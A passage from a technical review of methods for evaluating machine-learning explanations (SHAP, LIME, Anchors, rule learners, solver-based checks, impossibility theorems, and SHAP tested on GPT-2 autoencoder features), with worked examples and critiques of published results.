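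Biradar and colleagues used other measures of voting power, also based on abductive explanations. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, proposes another family of measures derived from Shapley values that might avoid the problems with SHAP.

The new values can be harder to compute. For certain logical circuits, fast algorithms exist for the usual Shapley values, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the values from $v_a$ is NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm probably doesn't exist. Their software, nuSHAP, estimates the values from random orders of the features. For complex models, it also checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs and counts a set as sufficient if no sampled input contradicts it. If few sampled inputs match the explained input on the set's features, the sample may contain no counterexample even when the set isn't sufficient.

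Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the top few features the most weight. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation. That fits the images of handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0.00, but not the iris flower data, where it was 0.84 and random rankings of the four features would give about 0.4. The comparison shows that choosing between contribution and sufficiency can change the top features on real data, but it can't show which ranking is better, because each program estimates something different.

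## Evaluating rule explanations: simplicity, stability and exact checks

A rule explanation predicts the model's output for every input that meets the rule's conditions, so researchers can check it without ranking any features. They can collect such inputs and count how often the model's output differs from the prediction. For some models, a program can prove that the two never differ. The result of either check depends on which inputs are included, since a rule that holds for nearly every real person can fail on combinations of features that nobody has.

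### Precision and coverage depend on the inputs

Adding conditions to a rule usually raises its precision but shrinks its coverage, so precise rules tend to be narrow. Ribeiro and colleagues found that, on data about released prisoners, an anchor for a boosted-tree model applied to 4.8% of test cases on average. Ten anchors chosen to apply to different cases together covered about half of the test cases.

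Papers also define coverage differently. Suppose a model classifies 350 of 1,000 patients as diabetic, and a rule for "diabetic" applies to 70 patients, 63 of whom the model classifies as diabetic. The rule's precision is 0.90. Its coverage is 7% as a share of all patients (70 of 1,000), but 18% as a share of those classified as diabetic (63 of 350). *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski, 2024) uses the second definition.

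The choice of inputs matters even more. Suppose a model predicts a high salary for everyone who is married and ignores all other features. In the data, half of the people are married and 40% are husbands, all of them married. Marital status has four possible values and family relationship has five. The rule "if the relationship is husband, the prediction is a high salary" then scores as follows:

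| Inputs | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1 | 0.40 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Every combination of values equally likely | 0.25 | 0.20 |

All three precisions are correct for their inputs. The first would meet Anchors' threshold of 0.95, although the model never uses the relationship. AXE had the same problem with annual and monthly income.

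For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the rule's conditions and copy all the other features from another row. A husband can therefore receive a single person's marital status, which gives the 0.50 in the second row. For images, they paste the selected patches onto a different picture. They admit the results are quite unrealistic and warn against comparing such explanations across images.

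### A score for whole sets of rules

Describing a whole model takes a set of rules, and a large set can be as hard to read as the model. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, proposed a score for algorithms that learn rules or decision trees from data. It combines three quantities:

- *Predictivity* is $P=1-L(g)/L(h)$, where $L(g)$ is the error of the rules on test data and $L(h)$ is the error of a trivial prediction, such as the average.
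- *Stability* is $S=2|R\cap R'|/(|R|+|R'|)$, where $R$ and $R'$ are the rule sets that the algorithm learns from two separate halves of the training data. Two runs would almost never choose exactly the same numerical threshold, so Margot and Luta first replace thresholds with the ranges they fall in.
- *Simplicity*, $C$, compares the total number of conditions in each algorithm's rules. It is the smallest total among the algorithms in the comparison, divided by this algorithm's total.

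The score is $\alpha_1P+\alpha_2S+\alpha_3C$, with weights that add up to 1. On 330 days of weather data, with the task of predicting ozone levels, equal weights give:

| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.29 | **0.63** |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Regression tree | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| NodeHarvest | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
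| RuleFit | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The ranking depends on the weights for predictivity, stability and simplicity, which Margot and Luta leave the analyst to choose. If simplicity counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the Covering Algorithm beats SIRUS by 0.68 to 0.54. If predictivity counts for 90%, RuleFit moves from last place to first.

They also warn that the score is meaningful only within one set of algorithms. This limitation matters because dropping one algorithm can reverse the order of two others. On their computer performance data, NodeHarvest scores 0.56 and the regression tree 0.52. Without the Covering Algorithm, which has the fewest conditions, every other algorithm's simplicity would rise, and the tree would lead by about 0.66 to 0.60.

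The individual quantities are crude too, as Margot and Luta acknowledge. The simplicity measure gives the same score to a hundred rules with one condition each and to one rule with a hundred conditions. Stability compares only how the rules are written, so replacing a feature with an identical copy makes a rule count as different.

Simpler rules can be at least as accurate as complex ones. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) learns rules that describe where two versions of a model disagree. In one experiment, an unrestricted decision tree produced about 550 rules with an average of 8.7 conditions and an accuracy of 0.59. Requiring each rule to cover at least 2.5% of the training samples gave 12 rules with an average of 4.2 conditions and an accuracy of 0.62. In another experiment, requiring 25% coverage left no rules.

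### The same decisions from different features

Margot and Luta compare rules with the true labels, which suits rules that replace a complex model. Rules that explain one should match its outputs instead. Kozielski and colleagues argue that even this is not enough, and that the rules should agree with the model in three respects:

1. *Decisions.* They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, $\kappa=(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of inputs on which the rules and the model agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both predict "no" for 90% of inputs and they agree on 90%, chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only 0.44.
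2. *Features used.* They compute the Jaccard similarity between the features in a rule and the same number of top features for the model.
3. *Ranking of the features.* They use Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

They tested this on 30 tabular datasets with random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees. Their basic rule learner reached an average kappa of at least 0.99 on the training data and about 0.83 on test data. But average feature overlap was only 0.18 to 0.25, and rank correlation was 0.11 to 0.15. Rules can therefore reproduce a model's decisions almost perfectly on the training data while using mostly different features.

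They then changed the learner to consider features in the model's order of importance. The overlap rose to 0.68–0.76, and the rank correlation to 0.68–0.78. On the 21 datasets where they also ran Anchors, its overlap was 0.34–0.52, compared with 0.72–0.78 for the new method.

This comparison is unfair to Anchors. A random forest doesn't directly show which features are important, so the researchers took them from SHAP or from permutation importance, which measures how much worse the model does after shuffling a feature. Their method receives this ranking as an input and is then tested on how well it agrees with the ranking. Anchors doesn't receive the ranking, and it looks for sufficient features rather than top contributors. The low overlap of the basic learner is better evidence, though some of it may come from correlated features that can replace each other.

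One of their examples also shows that perfect precision can mean little. To explain why a model approved a credit applicant, the new method returned a single condition, an instalment between 75.18 and 76.12. Its precision is 1 because every example in the data with an instalment in that range was approved. The model could still reject other applicants in that narrow range.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

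A logic solver is a program that finds values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist. To check a rule, researchers write the model as such a list. They add the rule's conditions and the requirement that the prediction be different. If the solver finds a solution, it is a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the rule guarantees the prediction:

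$$\text{for every input } x:\quad x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in A\;\Longrightarrow\; f(x)=f(v),$$

where $v$ is the input being explained and $A$ is the set of features in the rule. A minimal set with this property is an abductive explanation, the notion behind the logic-based criticism of Shapley values.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses exact checks to test rule explanations of boosted trees. It turns each path through a tree into an if-then statement about the number the tree adds to a class's score, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. The paper's smallest example sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one question per tree. For a pit viper that the model classifies as a reptile, Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins" as the explanation.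 A toad also meets these conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

The repaired rule, "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail", is easy to verify by hand. Its six conditions fix the scores of the six classes other than "reptile" between −0.0552 and −0.0537. The score for "reptile" depends only on whether the animal is venomous. It is 0.0290 for venomous animals and −0.0445 for the rest, so "reptile" always has the highest score.

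To find such a rule, the algorithm starts with all the input's features and tries to drop them one at a time. It drops a feature if the solver proves that the remaining ones still guarantee the prediction. When repairing an anchor, it tries to drop the features outside the anchor first, so that it is likely to keep more of the original rule.

The main experiment used models with 50 trees per class, each of depth 3. The researchers checked an explanation for every distinct row of five datasets. LIME doesn't return rules, so they treated its top features as a rule and gave it the number of features that a guaranteed rule needed.

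| Dataset | Rows | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME rules with a counterexample | Average conditions in an anchor | Average conditions after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans (Lending Club) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest (North Carolina) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
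| German Credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Across all 15,467 rows, 64% of the anchors and 61% of the LIME rules had a counterexample. The loan data are the exception, probably because a single feature often determines the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that their loan model relied only on the credit score when that score was very high or very low.

Ignatiev and colleagues are right that explanations with a counterexample are incorrect over the whole input space. But one counterexample among millions of combinations is enough to fail this test, and Anchors has a target precision of 0.95, not 1. LIME's lower failure rate doesn't make it the better method, since LIME was given the number of features to use and Anchors wasn't.

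### Counting the inputs on which a rule fails

Counting the counterexamples separates a rule that fails once from one that fails half the time. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, used a program that estimates how many solutions a logical formula has. The precision of a rule is then

$$\frac{\text{number of inputs that meet the rule and get the same prediction}}{\text{number of inputs that meet the rule}}.$$

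They trained small binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all 1 or −1, on three datasets and explained 300 predictions from each with Anchors. Anchors estimated its own precision at over 0.99 on average. The researchers compared this with the counts, first over all combinations of feature values and then only over inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule:

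| Dataset | Average gap, all combinations | Average gap, restricted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Re-arrest | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On the income data, a typical anchor therefore holds for about two thirds of all combinations. This proportion is far more informative than knowing only that a counterexample exists.

Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates can be unrealistically high. But Anchors estimates precision on rows that resemble the data, whereas the count gives every combination the same weight, so both numbers can be right, as in the example of the husbands. The restricted test doesn't remove this difference, because there are many more distant combinations than close ones. For example, with ten remaining features of four values each, three quarters of the inputs that differ in at most five features differ in exactly five.

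The counts are also approximate. At the settings used, the program guarantees each count only to within a factor of 1.8, with 80% confidence. The researchers rely on earlier tests in which the actual error was about 4%.

### Excluding impossible inputs

Exact checks include people who can't exist, such as unmarried husbands, so a rule can fail an exact check and still be reliable in use. For example, a solver found counterexamples to 99.4% of the anchors on the North Carolina data. In Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation on the same dataset, users who applied anchors for a boosted-tree model to real test cases were right 94.8% of the time. The two experiments used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to matter.

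One reply is to give the solver constraints that exclude impossible inputs. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) learns these constraints from the data as rules without exceptions, such as "every husband is married". A rule explanation then has to guarantee the prediction only for inputs that satisfy all the constraints, so it can be shorter. On the income data, the smallest guaranteed explanations shrank from 5.0 to 2.8 conditions on average for boosted trees and from 7.5 to 3.0 for binarized networks. Yu and colleagues also report that the measured correctness of LIME, SHAP and Anchors can improve significantly with constraints, so some of the earlier failures came from impossible inputs.

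Constraints have the opposite effect on explanations of how to change a prediction, making them longer. For boosted trees on the income data, the smallest set of features that has to change grew from an average of 1.1 features to 2.1, because many changes to a single feature would describe a person who could not exist.

The shorter rules can misrepresent how the model works. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues give a model that returns 1 if at least two of the features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1. For the input $(1,1,0)$, the guaranteed rule is "$a=1$ and $b=1$". If $a$ and $b$ are always 1 in the data whenever $c=0$, then "$c=0$" is also a valid minimal rule. A reader would take this rule to mean that $c=0$ favours an output of 1, but in this model $c=0$ can only count against that output.

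The constraints may also be false. The researchers extracted an average of nearly 2,000 constraints per dataset, each with at most five conditions, and on average a constraint held for about 99% of new cases. If those averages applied to a single dataset, a new case would violate about 18 constraints on average, although a few unusual cases may account for most of the violations. The guarantee doesn't cover any case that violates a constraint. The software can list the constraints behind each explanation, so a person can reject the explanation if one of them is wrong.

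Another reply is to replace the guarantee with a probability. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) describes a method that learns a statistical model of the data, then computes how likely the prediction is to stay the same when only the selected features are known. Unlikely inputs still count, but very little. The paper uses this method to test Anchors on 50 images of handwritten digits, with a classifier that tells 3s from 5s. The anchors kept the prediction with an average probability of only 0.66, against a target of 0.95. Impossible inputs therefore can't fully explain Anchors' failures, at least on images, where the altered copies that Anchors generates are very unrealistic. This result depends on how well the statistical model describes real digits.

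### The cost of exact checks

For the boosted trees in the 2019 experiment, a solver took less than 0.2 seconds to check an explanation on four of the datasets and 1.3 seconds on German Credit, which has 21 features. Repairs on German Credit took 8 seconds on average, and finding the shortest guaranteed rule took 63 seconds. In the worst case, the running time of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the model.

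Neural networks are much harder to check exactly. The binarized networks of Narodytska and colleagues had only about 25 neurons per layer, but the logical formula for one of them had 290,000 clauses. The largest network that Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues tested in 2022 had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 24 neurons, plus a final one of 2.

Recent work on larger models, such as Létoffé and colleagues' nuSHAP software, still relies on samples. Yu and colleagues also estimate precision from samples in their 2026 work on speeding up Anchors, and they report that the original search can take several hours for one input in some settings. A lender that needs guaranteed rules for its decisions would do better to choose a boosted-tree model small enough for a solver to handle.

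## Whether results on simple models carry over to complex ones

Most of the models that people want explained are too large for exact analysis. *Unifying Formal Explanations (2026)* notes that exact logical explanations are often intractable for neural networks and tree ensembles, so much of the literature covers decision trees, linear models and other simple classes. Applying results from such models to a deep network assumes that an explainer that fails on a simple model will probably fail on a complex one, and that an explainer that succeeds on a simple model deserves some confidence on a complex one. The first assumption is fairly safe when the cause of the failure is known, but the second is much weaker.

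### When a failure carries over

A neural network can compute a linear function exactly, so a failure on linear models refutes any claim that an explainer works on every network. LIME's failures can also be expected to carry over because its explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each model. For example, LIME can give a feature of a linear model a coefficient of zero when the feature's value falls in the middle one of five bins. Adding a complicated function of other features to the model can't correct this, because that function doesn't depend on the feature.

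An explanation method's failure on a simple model doesn't carry over to a complex model that lacks the cause of the failure. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient explainer is useless on a tree with three splits, but this isn't a reason to reject the explainer for a smooth network.

Sometimes the simplest model is the worst affected. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study importance rankings when a model with two strongly correlated features is retrained with another random seed. In a credit model, annual income may rank first in about half of the runs and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. They prove that no ranking can at once order such a pair, reflect each model and stay the same across retrained models. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

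The size of the problem depends on the type of model. Lasso, a linear regression that drops unneeded features, may keep one of the two features and drop the other, which makes the ratio of their importances infinite. In gradient-boosted trees, the ratio grows as $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so it is about 5 when $\rho=0.9$. In random forests, by a less formal argument, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. Someone who tested only Lasso would therefore overestimate the problem in random forests.

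### Exact on linear models, no better than guessing on networks

The best-known evidence against the half about success comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether a user can tell from an attribution how the model responds when one feature changes a little. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline: $\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
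- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does the common version of SHAP that treats features as independent.

The user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that the output rises with feature $j$ or that it falls. *Specificity* is the probability of choosing the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of choosing the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any decision rule that uses only its attributions,

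$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1,$$

which is no better than guessing. It requires that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also requires a moderately rich class of models, which must include functions that behave as either hypothesis prescribes near the input and continue in straight lines elsewhere. Networks built from the common ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions, meet this condition if they are reasonably large.

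One feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be spread evenly from −1 to 1, let the input be 0, and let the user ask about changes of up to 0.2. With one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at $f(0)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Now take a model that is a straight line through zero up to 0.2 and then continues with a different slope. The table gives the slope beyond 0.2 that produces a chosen attribution:

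| Model up to 0.2 | Slope beyond 0.2 for an attribution of 0 | Slope beyond 0.2 for an attribution of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with slope 1 | 1 | −5.25 |
| Flat | 0 | −6.25 |
| Falls with slope −1 | −1 | −7.25 |

The part of the model beyond 0.2 changes the average output without affecting the output near the input. The output near the input can therefore rise, stay flat or fall whether the attribution is 0 or 1.

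The general proof builds a model from such one-feature functions. By linearity, the attribution of feature $j$ equals the attribution of its own function, which completeness determines as above. This gives two models, one for each hypothesis, with the same attribution $\phi$. If a user who sees $\phi$ chooses the second hypothesis with probability $h$, specificity is at most $1-h$ and sensitivity is at most $h$, so their sum is at most 1.

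This is consistent with the good results on linear models. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its behaviour near the input can be inferred from its behaviour far away. Its attribution is $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, so a user who knows the feature's value and average can recover the slope by division, unless the two are equal. The inference from linear models can fail even for a small model, because a single bend is enough to break it. The models in the proof have no interactions and only a few linear pieces.

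Later papers sometimes misreport the theorem. Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey take the theorem to show that disagreement among methods is unavoidable, but it is about what a user can infer from a single method's output.

### How typical is the worst case?

The obvious objection is that the theorem is about the least favourable model in the class, which training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't rule out help from the training data or the learning algorithm, but they offer two replies to the objection.

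The first is a calculation for the models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $n\ge2$ and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$, for certain baselines, a complete and linear method gives the wrong sign for the slope more than a quarter of the time. (The proof also assumes that the baseline has mean zero, though this is missing from the statement.) For example, if $f(x)=x^2-x$ and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.7, the attribution at $x=1$ is $0-0.7=-0.7$, but the slope there is 1.

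The second reply is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three collections of images. The researchers trained ten networks on each, explained 20 test inputs per network, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. The two tasks were to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method performed close to random guessing on images.

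The results for the first task are weaker evidence than they seem, because they don't show that the networks' complexity was to blame for the poor predictions. The researchers predicted that the output would rise if the attribution exceeded a threshold. But on a linear model with a positive weight, the SHAP value is negative whenever the feature is below average, even though increasing the feature still raises the output. If values are spread symmetrically around the average, the rule therefore does no better than guessing on such a model. This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average, since no value lies below the minimum. The second task ignores signs, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

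The good results for LIME come from a version that samples close to the input and doesn't divide feature values into bins, so they may not hold for the default tabular version.

Another objection is that SHAP isn't meant to answer this question. Because it satisfies completeness, SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average, and it can do that well while revealing nothing about small changes. This is a fair defence of SHAP, but it doesn't justify how people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion "had no effect" on patients' survival. The theorem shows that near-zero values alone don't support that conclusion.

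### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about it. To find out whether a feature matters within a range of width $\delta$, one can draw $n$ random values from that range and check whether the output ever changes. If the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit, and the user cares about changes of at least $\varepsilon$, they give the probability of detecting one as

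$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries would detect a change 92% of the time. The test never gives a false positive, because the output doesn't change if it doesn't depend on the feature.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of queries needed. It assumes that the output changes on both sides of the point where the change is largest, but that point may lie at the edge of the range. In that case, the factor of 2 disappears, and the user needs 11 queries for a 90% chance of detection. The underestimate is much larger when several features change together. For ten features, the paper gives roughly 20,000 queries, but the corrected worst case is about 22 million.

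Querying the model directly therefore takes little compute for a question about one feature but is impractical for an open question about many. Limiting the model's steepness doesn't fix SHAP either, because all three models with an attribution of 0 in the table above have slopes between −1 and 1.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues consider a user who knows which class a tabular model belongs to, such as decision trees, and has seen one of its predictions. Many models in the class fit that prediction. An explanation is *informative* if it further restricts the outputs that these models can produce on a random sample of other inputs.

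By this definition, SHAP is uninformative on trees of arbitrary depth. A SHAP value depends on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with the input. When features are continuous, randomly sampled points share no values with the input. A deep enough tree can put a tiny leaf around each sampled point and assign that leaf any output without changing the SHAP values. SHAP remains uninformative after any finite number of explanations, and even if the user knows that the model has no interactions.

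SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, though perhaps only barely. The proof needs a sample of about $2^K$ points for trees of depth $K$, which is more than a million for a depth of 20. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement and don't claim that it makes an explanation useful. Their negative results concern only what a user can rule out with certainty, so an explanation might still make some models much less likely. They accept that explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

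Gradients can work on a simple class of models and fail on a slightly larger one. On linear models, one prediction and its gradient determine the whole model. If the model may also have wiggles too small to matter for its predictions, the gradient becomes uninformative, because a wiggle can be arbitrarily steep at the input. This also limits a claim by Bilodeau and colleagues that gradients always detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, because no single size is small enough for all differentiable models.

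LIME and SHAP are less fragile in this respect because they average over many outputs. If two models' outputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, each expected output in the Shapley formula differs by at most $\varepsilon$, so each Shapley value differs by at most $2\varepsilon$. Garreau and von Luxburg proved a similar bound for LIME. Results on linear models therefore carry over to nearly linear networks, provided the networks are also nearly linear on the explainer's artificial inputs.

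### Formulas for a model with attention

Researchers can also extend the theory to more complex models. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau study a text classifier with one layer of attention, the mechanism current language models use to weigh the words in a text.

The classifier turns the word at position $t$ into a vector $e_t$, which encodes both the word and its position. Two matrices turn this vector into a key $k_t=W_ke_t$ and a value $v_t=W_ve_t$. A query $q$, which belongs to a special token that stands for the whole text, determines how much weight each word gets:

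$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(q^\top k_t/\sqrt m)}{\sum_u\exp(q^\top k_u/\sqrt m)},$$

where $m$ is the length of the key vectors. A final layer $W_\ell$ turns each value into a single number, $s_t=W_\ell v_t$. The output is

$$f=\sum_t\alpha_ts_t,$$

and the review counts as positive if $f>0$. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ determines how much a word counts, and $s_t$ determines in which direction. (The paper allows several such units, called heads, and averages their outputs.) For one head, the explanations are:

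| Explanation | Result for the word at position $t$ |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | $\alpha_t$ |
| Gradient with respect to $e_t$ | $\alpha_t\bigl[W_v^\top W_\ell^\top+\frac{s_t-f}{\sqrt m}\,W_k^\top q\bigr]$ |
| LIME | approximately $\frac32(\alpha_ts_t-\alpha'_ts'_t)$ |

The primes refer to the placeholder that replaces a deleted word.

All three contain $\alpha_t$, which explains why they often correlate. But attention weights leave out the final layer. Suppose two words each have a weight of 0.10, one with $s_t=2$ and the other with $s_t=-2$, and a third has a weight of 0.30 and $s_t=0$. Attention ranks the third word first and the other two equal. If the placeholder contributes nothing, LIME gives the three words 0.3, −0.3 and 0, which better describes how they affect the output.

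The gradient is a vector, so users have to reduce it to one number. Taking its length loses the sign, but multiplying the gradient by $e_t$ can preserve it. In one review from the paper, LIME and the gradient multiplied by $e_t$ both showed that "questionable" counted against a positive prediction. Attention weights can't show this because they are never negative.

The factor $\frac32$ in the LIME formula appears to be a mistake. The theorem assumes that the text fills only a small part of the model's window, so deleting words hardly changes the sum in the denominator of $\alpha_t$. The output is then almost linear in the presence of each word, and least squares recovers a linear function exactly, which gives a factor of 1. The proof treats every number of deletions as equally likely among copies that keep a given word, but such copies tend to have fewer deletions. The factor does not affect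 the ranking of the words. In longer texts, deletions can shift attention to the remaining words and raise the factor, which may be why the printed formula matched the researchers' runs of LIME well.

These formulas go beyond models that ignore word order, but the classifier is still simple in that its output is a sum with one term per word, so you can read each word's contribution directly. In a network with many layers, each position soon mixes information from many words. The researchers warn that approximation errors could grow from layer to layer. They also trained a six-layer classifier and compared LIME with the first layer's attention weights on one review. The correlation was 0.67 when they ignored LIME's signs. This suggests a connection on that review, but doesn't test whether the LIME formula holds for deeper networks.

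### SHAP on features inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP against interventions in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their autoencoder represented the activity of the model's eighth layer with 32,768 features.

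1. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive.
2. They used SHAP to explain the probe's output on 2,000 sentences and averaged the values for each feature.
3. They increased each of 116 frequently active features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.
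4. They compared the two rankings of the features, first by size and then with signs.

| Probe | Score | Rank correlation for importance | Rank correlation for direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP's two importance correlations were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but its direction correlations weren't. SHAP therefore weakly indicated which features had large effects but didn't reliably indicate the direction of the effects. On the neural probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed much better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between explanation methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

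Averaging the SHAP values explains the result for direction more simply than GPT-2's complexity does. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged SHAP value equals its weight times the difference between its mean in the 2,000 sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the sign of this difference is mostly due to chance. The average therefore loses the weight's sign, even though that sign predicted direction fairly well. SHAP values for individual sentences don't have this problem and predicted direction better than the averages did, although their correlations with the measured effects were only 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

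In another test, the researchers edited 100 pairs of sentences and checked whether SHAP ranked the features that changed above randomly chosen ones. SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a short clause with a sentiment word, but only 0.52 when they deleted such a word, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may also matter, because they read the features only at the last token, and the added clause always came at the end.

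The main limitation is that SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured effects in GPT-2. The SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, so any mismatch must come from the averaging, the interventions or a difference between the probe and GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review without influencing which word GPT-2 predicts next. A fairer test of SHAP would compute its values for GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" and compare them with the effects of the same interventions.
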